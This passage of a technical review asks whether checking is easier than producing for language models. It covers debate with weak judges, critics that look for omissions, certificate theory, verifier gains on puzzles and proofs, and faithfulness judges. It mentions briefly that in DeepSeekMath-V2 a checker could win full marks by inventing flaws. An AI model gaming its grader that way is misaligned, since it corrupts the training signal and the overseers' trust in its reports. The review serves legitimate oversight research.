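Newer experiments mostly test whether an opponent still helps when the judge sees the whole question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) had a stronger model solve programming and logic problems, another copy of it criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge it. In three of five pairings, the judge's score for telling right solutions from wrong ones was 7 to 16 points higher than when it heard only the solver. The other two showed no gain. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked its objections instead of just repeating them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit. Five pairings is a small sample, but if the result holds, most of the benefit comes from a single critique, which takes less computation than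 a longer debate.

Jiang and colleagues found that weak judges got 49.2% of expert-level exam questions right after a standard debate between two models. The judges got 62.1% right when the models could concede and worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed. This cooperative version assumes that neither model is trying to deceive anyone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on scientific topics that few of them knew. About half started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing on a question with two answers. Hearing only one side did not help. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from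 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that people judged claims about COVID-19 better after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

A judge's reliability also varies with the case. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges decided 72% of debates correctly for one detective story and 29% for another. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide for a summary that resembles the second story.

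### Can a critic show that nothing important is missing?

In principle, an opponent can deal with omissions efficiently. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice has to name the best one, because otherwise her opponent Bob will name a better one and win. In the same way, an opponent could answer the official's summary with a better one of the same length, and the minister would only have to compare the two instead of considering every possible summary.

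This works only if the opponent finds the better summary when there is one. Critics can help somewhat with this. In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues, most of the model's critiques were about missing content, and help also produced the largest increase there. But those texts were short, and their readers knew which topic the summary had to cover.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models catch wrong answers and missing ones. Models reviewed 240 lists of acceptable answers to a question. Some lists had two wrong answers added, and others had two right answers removed. The models caught 71% to 86% of the wrong answers but restored only 10% to 15% of the missing ones. The largest model restored more, but only by proposing many unsupported additions. If critics do as badly with summaries, a critic that reports no omissions lowers a 10% chance of an important omission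 only to about 9%. The models worked alone and without extra information, and better-equipped reviewers may narrow the difference.

Even plain deletions can be hard to notice. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify what had been removed from a text. They did poorly, and worse when less was missing. They did much better when a placeholder marked each gap, but a real summary has no placeholders.

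Two methods from November 2026 try to give the critic something to look for. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) replaces a particular fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this lowers the probability a language model assigns to the summary. If the summary states the fact, the drop should be large. Given one summary that includes a fact and one that omits it, the method ranks them correctly about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Someone still has to choose which facts to test.

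*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) makes that choice automatically for medical records. The program learns from doctors' past summaries which sentences they tend to include, then lists sentences of that kind that a new summary leaves out. A doctor can then check a short list of candidates instead of the whole record. The program takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents per summary. But because it relies on what earlier doctors chose to include, a fact that matters only for this patient and seldom appears in past summaries could easily be missing from both the new summary and the list.

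## Do short certificates predict what language models can check? Puzzles, plans and mathematics

Many of the critics in those tests were language models, and how much they caught varied widely with the kind of flaw. If the theory of certificates applies to models, it should predict part of this variation. A model should be better at judging answers than at producing them when the answers come with short certificates, as a completed Sudoku does. This advantage, which researchers call the generation–verification gap, should shrink when answers come without certificates. The gap is easiest to measure on puzzles, plans and mathematics, because a program or an expert can determine which answers are right.

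### From a class of problems to a particular model

The definition of NP concerns how a checker's work grows as problems get larger. Applying it to a language model takes four further assumptions.

One assumption is that the problems in a test are as hard as the worst cases. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that generating text that meets a constraint can be NP-hard even when checking the constraint is quick. Its example is picking numbers from a list so that they add up to a target. But this becomes difficult only as the list grows. A list of five numbers allows 32 selections, and a model can try them all.

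Another assumption is that the checker never misreads a step. Language models do misread steps, so a certificate that a program can check quickly can be too long for a model to check reliably. Suppose a model is checking the colouring of a network with 50 links, and on each link it has an independent 2% chance of wrongly seeing a clash. It will approve a correct colouring only about 36% of the time, because it has to read all 50 links correctly.

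In the theory, a checker can also take more steps on a longer input. A language model that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately passes the question through the same number of layers however long the question is. If it can write out its reasoning first, it can take more steps on longer questions, though there is still a limit on how much it can write.

Finally, the checker needs to have the certificate. If a competition problem asks how many ways there are to seat some guests, the answer "204" comes without a certificate, so the checker has to count the seatings again.

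### Measuring the gap

Comparing the percentage of problems a model solves with the percentage of answers it judges correctly is misleading, because guessing gets half of the judgments right but solves almost no problems. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a better measure in *Mind the Gap*. They have a model produce many answers, keep the ones a checker approves, and define the gap as the accuracy of the approved answers minus the accuracy of all the answers.

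Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use the same idea under the name "verifier gain". If a share a of the answers is correct, and the checker approves a share t of the correct answers and f of the wrong ones, then

gain = at / (at + (1 − a)f) − a.

Suppose 40% of the answers are correct and the checker approves 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 67% of the approved answers are correct, a gain of 27 percentage points. If instead 90% of the answers are correct and the checker approves everything, its verdicts are 90% accurate but the gain is zero.

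### An argument from the design of transformers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can work on many parts of the text at once but has to wait for the layer below. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, argue that this design makes checking easier than generating:

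1. Picture a deduction as a route through a network of one-way links. Each point is a statement, and each link is a valid inference.
2. To check a proposed route, look up each of its links. No lookup depends on another, so they can all happen at once. If the layers are wide enough, a fixed number of them can check a route of any length.
3. To find a route, explore outwards from the start. Which points are two links away depends on which are one link away, so these steps have to happen in order. Theorists believe that no fixed number of layers is enough for every network.
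4. A transformer can therefore check deductions that it cannot produce.

Checking a route is in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that output the majority value of their inputs. Deciding whether a route exists is among the hardest problems in NL, the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it can guess. The argument relies on the conjecture that TC⁰ does not contain all of NL.

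Feng and colleagues also wrongly make the stronger claim that even TC¹ circuits, whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, probably cannot find a route. All of NL is known to lie inside TC¹. Once a circuit has computed which points are joined by routes of up to four links, it can compute in one round which are joined by routes of up to eight. In a network of 1,000 points, ten such doublings cover every route.

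The main argument holds despite this mistake, but it describes a model that answers in a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning runs all its layers again for every token (a word or part of a word), so it can explore outwards one step at a time, which is how ordinary programs find routes quickly. Most leading models now reason at length before they answer, so the argument has little bearing on them.

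It also shows only that a transformer with suitable settings could check a route. The early experiments suggested that training often didn't produce those settings.

### GPT-4 on colourings and plans

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) on problems whose solutions a short program can check. They doubted that complexity theory would predict how well the model could check answers, arguing that a task's formal difficulty should hardly matter if a model mostly retrieves approximate matches for text it has seen.

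In the Game of 24, the player has to make 24 from four numbers, for example 1 × 1 × 4 × 6. Graph colouring means giving linked points different colours. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the action names replaced by unrelated words such as "succumb". The last column of the table is calculated from the error counts published by Stechly and colleagues.

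| Task | Correct before filtering | Correct answers that GPT-4 rejected | Wrong answers that GPT-4 approved | Correct among approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 25% | 21% | 10% | 72% |
| Graph colouring | 24% | 96% | 7% | 17% |
| Blocksworld | 31% | 15% | 19% | 67% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 21% | 97% | 0.5% | 60% (3 of 5) |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct answers. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, while rejecting everything would have been right 76.4% of the time. The answers it approved were slightly less likely to be correct than the average answer. A modest rate of misreading could explain why it rejected so many correct answers. If a graph had 20 links and GPT-4 had an independent 15% chance of seeing a false clash on each, it would reject 96% of correct colourings. Its written criticisms did mention links that were not in the graph.

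The two Blocksworld tasks are the clearest evidence against using certificate length alone to predict what a language model can check. Plans in both tasks have the same length and follow the same rules, so their certificates are equally short. But changing only the names raised the share of correct plans that GPT-4 rejected from 15% to 97%.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was poor at checking in general. That seems too harsh for the Game of 24 and ordinary Blocksworld, where keeping only the answers it approved would have more than doubled the share that were correct. But they mainly tested a loop in which GPT-4 revised its answer until it approved one, for up to 15 rounds, so a false rejection meant discarding a good answer. The loop cut its success at colouring from 16% to 2%. When a program checked the answers and GPT-4 simply tried again up to 25 times, it solved 44%.

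The theory was right that a check taking little computation existed, since the researchers' own program for checking colourings was a single loop. But the theory did not help predict whether GPT-4 could carry out the check.

### Checks that a model has to learn

Song and colleagues found the same problem with four-by-four Sudokus. They used base models, which had not been trained as assistants. Each model produced 128 answers to each of 288 puzzles and judged every answer.

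The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen-2, with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), solved 8.8% of the puzzles. Of the grids it approved when checking its own answers, 25.8% were correct, which is a large gain even though most were still wrong. Keeping only approved answers did not improve accuracy for the versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion version's verdicts barely distinguished correct grids from wrong ones. It solved 2.1% of the puzzles, and a checker that approved 90% of its correct grids and 20% of its wrong ones would have raised this to 8.8%.

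The proof that Sudoku is NP-hard concerns grids of unlimited size. Song and colleagues used a size with only 288 completed grids, which a program could list in full. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a gap here. It is still reasonable to expect one, because checking a grid means looking for repeats in 12 short groups of numbers. Most of the models did show a gap on school mathematics, where checking has a less obvious advantage. Song and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contained many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudokus. They offered this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

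An experiment with a much smaller model supports the idea that checking has to be learned. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used Pythia-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and the NP-complete problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. They trained the model on pairs of orderings of the points, one a valid round trip and one not, and then tested it on new pairs.

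The model preferred the valid round trip in 99.3% of the new pairs. When it had to produce a round trip itself, it never found one, even for the networks it had seen in training. This is an extreme form of the pattern that the certificate view predicts. The test was fairly easy, though, because the model only had to choose the better of two orderings, which is less demanding than accepting or rejecting a single one, and guessing would score 50%.

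Razin and colleagues also explain how one set of parameters can be good at checking and useless at generating. The score that their model gives an answer is

β × ln(probability now / probability before training),

where β is a fixed positive number. The score depends on how much the probability of an answer has changed, and the probability itself can stay tiny. They prove that such a model can score every correct answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if its total probability of producing a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). Suppose that factor is 1,000 and the model originally produced a valid round trip once in 10^12 attempts. After training it can tell valid round trips from invalid ones perfectly and still produce one at most once in a billion attempts.

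A model with one billion parameters learned to check a hard problem almost perfectly, while a model with seven billion that had not been taught to check Sudokus failed even on tiny ones. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but training seems to have mattered more than size.

### Newer models on problems of this kind

*MathConstraint* (2026) generates combinatorial problems and uses a program to check every answer. A model has to say whether a solution exists and, if so, supply one. Without tools, the leading and near-leading models of spring 2026 averaged 80.5% on the easier set and 42.0% on the harder set, where none of the 12 models tested reached 70%.

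The models were much better at reporting whether a solution existed than at giving a full answer that passed the program's check. The difference was 54.4 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B and 53.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Often a model reported that a solution existed but gave one that didn't work. In other cases it failed to find a solution and reported that there was none.

Complexity theory does not predict a difference of this size, because a fast method for deciding NP-complete problems can also be used to find their solutions quickly. A more likely explanation is that a model can get "yes" right by guessing or from a general impression, but it can't guess a whole solution. The difference shrank when the models could use tools.

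None of this measures how well these models check a solution they are given. Lu and colleagues come closer to measuring that. They tested 37 models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine tasks and found larger verifier gains on Sudoku, 3-SAT and two sets of mathematics problems than on tasks that depended on recalling facts. They attribute the larger gains on Sudoku and 3-SAT to the difference between exponential time for solving and polynomial time for checking.

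The prediction fits the other tasks less well. Matrix multiplication was not among the tasks with high gains. Lu and colleagues state that there is no shortcut for checking a matrix product, but Freivalds's method of multiplying by a random column is one. It may be useless at this scale, since for 3×3 matrices it takes 27 multiplications, as many as computing the product again. Checking did help with the mathematics problems, although their answers are single numbers, which often certify nothing.

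Who wrote the answer also mattered a great deal, which the theory doesn't account for. Checkers gained most on answers from an unrelated family of models, less on those from their own family, and least on their own. The more a solver's answers resembled the checker's own, the more wrong ones the checker approved. A Sudoku certificate is equally good whoever supplies it, so the difference comes from mistakes the models share.

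The strongest models in the study gained almost nothing from checking their own work, perhaps because they had already checked it while writing it. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of those by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek's models, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families. As models learn to check their answers while writing them, the measured gain from a second check can disappear even though checking is still easier than solving.

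### Written proofs

Proofs in prose are a looser kind of certificate. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had three models write solutions to recent mathematics olympiad problems. Experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found 58% of the steps correct.

Pandit and colleagues had each of the three models check its own solutions. On nearly every problem, the models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when writing them. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A model that approved every step would score the same on checking as on solving, so any useful checking would make the checking score higher.

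The grading exaggerates the difference further, because a step that depended on an earlier mistake counted as wrong. If a ten-step solution has a mistake at step 4 and every later step depends on it, the writer scores three out of ten. A checker who spots that one mistake can mark all the later steps wrong too and score ten out of ten.

Comparing different checkers is more informative. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps that a checker approves and the share of wrong steps that it rejects, so a checker that approves everything scores 50%.

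| Checker | Balanced accuracy on single steps |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3% |

The weak checkers approved nearly everything, the opposite of GPT-4's failure with colourings. A checker can look for a specific clash between colours, but a gap in a proof is harder to spot because the proof can still read smoothly. In one solution, a model proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs, and a checker approved the step without mentioning the gap.

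With more time to reason, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B rose from 61.5 to 74.6 on a related score that penalises checkers for favouring one verdict. A majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks barely helped a smaller model in the same family. This fits the point about fixed computation, because following a proof takes many steps in order, and repeating a quick check doesn't add those steps.

Pandit and colleagues noticed that the models that were better at checking were roughly those that were better at mathematics, and suggested that some ability to solve such problems may be needed to check them. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports more encouraging results for small models. Their balanced accuracy came within about 10% of the leading models', although their verdicts were less consistent. A set of prompts aimed at their typical mistakes brought Qwen3.5-35B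 level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the small models apparently had the necessary mathematical ability but were not using it without those prompts.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, started from the observation that there was no gap to exploit. Models often approved proofs with obvious flaws, so their verdicts were little use for training a better writer of proofs. The researchers therefore trained a checker:

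1. Experts graded sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (seriously flawed).
2. A model learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its grade.
3. The model could earn full marks by predicting a low grade and inventing flaws to justify it. The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the flaws that the first one reported were real.
4. The first checker's grades then served to train a model that wrote proofs.

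Shao and colleagues found that confirming a reported flaw was easier than finding one, and that models needed fewer examples to learn to do so. The certificate view predicts this, because a report points the second checker to the alleged flaw. In the last two rounds of training, the system graded new proofs without human help. It failed a proof if the second checker confirmed enough reports of flaws by vote, and passed it if repeated searches found no valid flaw.

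In the final tests, the search stopped early only if a proof passed 64 separate checks. Checks by a single model are not independent, but if they were, and each had a 5% chance of catching a flaw, a flawed proof would pass all 64 about 4% of the time. Human experts graded the results and found that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90.

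That is strong evidence that a model can learn to check prose proofs well enough to be useful. It also means that the gap between checking and producing can change for the same task, since prose proofs had no useful gap until somebody trained a checker.

### The verifier's law

In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He calls this the verifier's law. It is a claim about which tasks training improves, though people sometimes treat it as another way of saying that checking is easier than solving. In the usual method, reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The checker can be a program or an answer key, and the model being trained may be bad at checking.

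A task can therefore be easy to verify in this sense without having a certificate. A grader with an answer key can easily mark "204" right or wrong, even if nothing about the number shows that it is right.

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 kinds of problem for training, each with a program that creates examples and marks the answers. Some problems, such as Sudokus made by blanking out squares in a finished grid, are easy to mark without solving them. Others are not, such as counting the rearrangements of a list that meet certain conditions, where the answer is a number with nothing alongside it to help check it. For tasks from programming contests, though, the marking program can run a known solution and compare the answers.

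Zeng and colleagues started from a small model that had stopped improving much on its original training problems. Training it on the 400 new kinds of problem raised its average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, despite using over three times as much computing. This shows that varied, automatically marked problems are valuable for training. The comparison doesn't test whether ease of training rises with ease of checking, because the original problems were also marked automatically.

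Easy checking is also not enough for a model to learn. A model that never finds the factors of a 2,000-digit number gets the same score for every attempt, so it has nothing to learn from. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by raising the difficulty only when the model succeeds at the current level.

Feedback on partial answers can help as well. In an example by Botta and colleagues, only one sequence of binary choices is correct and the model guesses each choice at random. With 20 choices, it needs about 21 million guesses on average if the sequence is checked only at the end, and 40 if a checker rejects each wrong choice at once. But that checker has to determine whether a partial answer can still lead to a correct complete one. For the problem of picking numbers that add up to a target, this would be as hard as solving the problem.

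The broad pattern of recent progress fits Wei's law. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Training on automatic feedback is a plausible cause. Some of the gap could also come from measurement, since progress is easier to demonstrate on tasks with an agreed way of marking answers.

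DeepSeekMath-V2 suggests that researchers can move some tasks across this divide by training a checker, at least where experts largely agree on the grades. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains that without an exact test, the checker can only judge quality approximately. Choosing the answers it scores highest makes a good answer more likely but can't guarantee one.

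## Measured gaps on facts and summaries

A language model asked for the final score of a 2013 basketball game has nothing to search through. Its training either left a usable trace of the score or didn't. A proposed score such as "102 to 95" also has no certificate, because nothing about it shows that it is right. If models judge such answers better than they produce them, complexity theory can't explain why.

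*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of generation–verification gap. A computational gap is the kind Sudoku ought to show. A factual gap is a difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, as when someone can't think of a name but can pick it out of a list. An aesthetic gap arises when someone can tell which of two stories is better but couldn't have written it. Factual gaps are the easiest to study, because researchers can choose exactly which sentences teach a model a fact and can mark its answers right or wrong.

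### Invented facts

Davidson and colleagues created 150 facts about things that don't exist, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. After each training pass, they asked the models to name the cure, and separately asked whether a proposed cure was right. They measured verification by balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 50%.

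The models consistently learned to verify facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, their verdicts were much more accurate than chance while they could produce almost none of the answers. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never closed for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. The training loss, which developers normally watch to see how well a model is learning, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

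The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models soon lost the ability to produce the invented answers, but their ability to judge answers declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score. Larger models kept more of this ability, as did models that had trained for longer on the original facts.

In a third experiment, the researchers replaced the answer in every training sentence, so that a different drug now cured the disease. The models switched to the new answer and almost stopped producing the old one, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The training data didn't mark the old answer as no longer correct, and real news often doesn't either.

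The models had learned more than the name of the drug. When asked whether Hoibalbali cured malaria, they did about as well as before training. The timing of the gap could be quite different for facts scattered across the web, because the training sentences were short, clear and repetitive, and the models had already finished their main training.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

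Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on closing values of the S&P 500 index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They chose these subjects because the web covers share prices heavily, basketball less and old lottery draws hardly at all. To create false statements, they changed the index values by up to 2% and the scores by 1 to 10 points, and they replaced two of the five lottery numbers.

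The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify but not produce facts with more coverage, and could do both for facts with still more. Basketball games from around 2013 were in the middle group. GPT-5.4 produced the right score for 50% of them, accepted 80% of the right scores and rejected 88% of the wrong ones.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about one of these games, Alice is right, and each asks GPT-5.4 to confirm their version. If the two verdicts are independent, the model confirms only Alice's version 70% of the time, only Bob's 2.4%, both 10%, and neither 18%. If asked for the score directly, it would be right about half the time.

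The averages over all three subjects are less impressive than they look. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses about the rest. It will produce about k of the answers, because a guess at an exact score is almost never right. But half of its guesses about whether a statement is true will be right, giving it a verification score of k + (1 − k)/2. The last column of this table applies that formula to the published figures.

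| Model | Answers produced correctly | Verification score | Score expected from knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 50% |

Guessing alone could explain nearly all of these averages. Davidson and colleagues report that the gap widens in smaller models, but these figures subtract one score from the other without correcting for guessing. By this measure, GPT-5.4 nano has a gap of 39 points even though its verdicts were less accurate than coin tosses. It often declined to produce an answer, especially for lottery draws, but it never declined to verify one.

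The evidence for a real factual gap is stronger where guessing can't explain the scores. On the 2013 basketball games, a model that either knew the answer or guessed would score 75% on verification, and GPT-5.4 scored 84%. The invented facts are even stronger evidence, because the models verified them well but could produce almost none of them.

More time to reason didn't help the models produce facts. At a higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 accepted more of the true statements (90% instead of 82%) but rejected slightly fewer of the false ones (61% instead of 64%). GPT-5.4 mini changed in the same way but much more, and its rejection rate for false statements fell from 54% to 43%. Extra reasoning helped checkers of mathematical proofs because they could work through the steps, but a model can't work out a lottery result by reasoning. In one response about a 2002 draw, a Gemini model wrote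 that it had no database to consult, then accepted the statement on the grounds that statements in such questions are usually accurate.

Pop charts gave a real-world version of the replaced-answer experiment, because the song at a given position often changes from week to week. Models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. The effect faded for songs from five weeks away.

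### Judging one's own answers

Song and colleagues found practically no gap on facts, though they had found a large one on Sudoku for only the biggest models. They tested Qwen-2 models on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions collection. The three larger models answered correctly 14%, 29% and 41% of the time. Keeping only the answers a model approved never raised its accuracy by as much as one percentage point. They had expected this, reasoning that a model that never learned a fact can't use it to check an answer either.

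Davidson and colleagues reply that a factual gap exists only at intermediate levels of exposure and that Qwen-2 may have seen the relevant facts often enough to close it. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' accuracy of at most 41%, unless the models knew some of the answers very well and had hardly seen the others.

A simpler explanation is that the two studies set different tasks. Davidson and colleagues created most of their wrong answers by altering correct ones, while Song and colleagues had each model check its own mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It may correctly reject Perth when someone else suggests it, but it will probably approve Sydney, because the error that led to the answer also affects the check. A model can therefore be useful for checking other people's facts even if it can't reliably check its own.

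### Two-word summaries

An experiment on training gives indirect evidence of a gap in summarizing. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, taught small models to write better summaries from records of which of two summaries people preferred. One method trains the writer directly to make the preferred summaries more likely. The other goes through a second model, the scorer:

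1. Train the scorer to predict which summary people prefer.
2. Have the writer produce 25 summaries of each text.
3. Use the scorer to rank them.
4. Train the writer to make the top summary more likely and the bottom one less likely.

The longer method adds no information about what people like, because the scorer learned from the same records. Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions both methods produce models that write equally well. In their experiments, the longer method had a win rate about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, as judged by GPT-4o, whether they used all the records or only a fraction. The starting model and the training algorithm were the same for both methods.

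They tested several explanations and found the most support for the idea that a good scorer is simpler than a good writer, and so easier to learn from limited data. A scorer much smaller than the writer picked out good summaries about as well as a scorer the same size as the writer. Scorers that rated a whole summary at once also predicted people's preferences better than scorers that built up a rating word by word, the way a writer produces text.

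If this explanation is right, the advantage of the longer method should disappear when scoring is no simpler than writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by cutting the summaries to two words, which leaves almost nothing to plan. The advantage fell to at most about one percentage point.

They then kept summaries at normal length but measured quality with ROUGE-L, which counts how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. A scorer needs the reference to apply this measure reliably, and anyone who has it can copy it. The longer method had no advantage on this measure.

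These tests support the explanation, because it could easily have failed them. But besides changing the length, the two-word version took its preferences from GPT-4o instead of people, and two words may leave little room for any method to improve. The experiment also concerns which summary people like. A scorer can learn to prefer clear, well-organised summaries without learning to compare them with the source, so such a gap doesn't show that models are good at checking faithfulness.

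### How accurate are faithfulness judges?

For *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries by whether the source supported them. Labels from Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the AI judges, differed from the person's on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark. Labels from Llama-3.1-8B differed on up to 29%. Some of these differences could be the person's mistakes.

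A judge's errors on single sentences accumulate over a whole summary. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of faithful sentences and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one sentence in 41% of faithful five-sentence summaries. If it checked the official's 20 claims about the railway accident one by one, it would have an 88% chance of raising at least one false alarm, even if every claim had support.

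Small specialised detectors can also raise many false alarms. *TrueBrief* (2026) reports scores which, on the usual reading, mean that its best detectors caught more than three quarters of the unfaithful summaries in a standard test set, but that only about a third of the summaries they flagged were unfaithful. It also found that longer answers tend to be less faithful, as one would expect if each extra claim adds a chance of error.

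Errors in AI summaries can be hard to see. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order as common distortions, and describes checking for faithfulness as an open problem. For example, "The operator cut inspections because the signal had failed" reverses the cause in "The signal failed because the operator had cut inspections" while using nearly the same words.

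Benchmarks can also underrate a good error detector, because it loses points for finding errors that the original annotators missed. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two leading models marked the unsupported parts of summaries, and people then reviewed those marks alongside the benchmarks' original labels. The study concluded that fixed benchmarks are a limited way to test detectors.

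### How often are summaries unfaithful?

The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that ranks models by how often their summaries are unfaithful. Each model summarizes the same articles, and a detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations. According to AI CERTs, the best model had a hallucination rate of 3.3% when Vectara released a harder version with about 7,700 articles in November 2025. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* gives 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since replaced. Both figures are second-hand.

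These rates are themselves the verdicts of an automatic judge. If a share p of the summaries is unfaithful, and the judge flags a share d of those and f of the faithful ones, the rate it reports is

pd + (1 − p)f.

Suppose the judge catches 80% of unfaithful summaries and reports a rate of 12%. The true rate is 9.3% if the judge also flags 5% of faithful summaries, but only 2.9% if it flags 10% of them. The judge can also rank two models wrongly if one model's writing style sets off more false alarms. Vectara has tried to improve its judging with FaithJudge, which consults examples of errors labelled by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that this made automatic evaluation substantially better.

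### Why 98% and 80% are not comparable

Suppose that 2% of a model's summaries are unfaithful, and that a judge correctly classifies 80% of the unfaithful ones and 80% of the faithful ones. Comparing the model's 98% with the judge's 80% doesn't show that models write summaries better than they check them, because a judge who approved every summary would also score 98%.

Out of 1,000 summaries, 20 are unfaithful, and the judge flags 16 of them. It also flags 196 of the 980 faithful ones, so only 16 of its 212 flags, or 7.5%, are correct. The same judge looks much better on a benchmark where unfaithful summaries are common.

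| Unfaithful summaries | Alarms that are true | Approved summaries that are faithful |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 99.5% |
| 10% | 30.8% | 97.3% |
| 30% | 63.2% | 90.3% |
| 50% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

In the first row, 98% of all the summaries were faithful, compared with 99.5% of those the judge approved. By Song and colleagues' measure, this is a positive gap of 1.5 percentage points, even though the judge's score is far below the writer's. But the judge also rejected 196 faithful summaries, which somebody has to rewrite or check by hand. That extra work may be worthwhile for medical records but probably not for news alerts.

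If 2% of summaries are unfaithful and a judge catches 80% of those, it must wrongly flag no more than about 1.6% of the faithful ones for half of its alarms to be true. If an alarm counts only when two judges raise it, and their mistakes are independent, the share of alarms that are true rises to 24.6%, but the pair catches only 64% of unfaithful summaries.

Two AI judges are unlikely to be fully independent. In Davidson and colleagues' tests on facts, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score 2.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated, and the same false share price 3.3 times as often.

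### Missing text

A judge can look for unsupported claims by examining each sentence of a summary, but when the summary leaves something out, there is no sentence to examine. The models that did poorly in *AbsenceBench* had both the complete text and the shortened one, which an ordinary program could have compared line by line. Reasoning models often wrote three times as many tokens of reasoning as the document contained.

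One proposed cause is how transformers work. At each layer, the model compares the words it is processing with other words in its input and draws information from those that match. A deleted sentence leaves no words to match, which would explain why the models did better when placeholders marked the gaps.

Omissions were also a problem in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes. A verification panel reviewed possible errors in the notes and upheld 32.2% of the reported wrong doses, 24.6% of the reported fabrications and 6.1% of the reported omissions. The figure for omissions could be low partly because people disagree about what a note needs to include, whereas a dose is either right or wrong.

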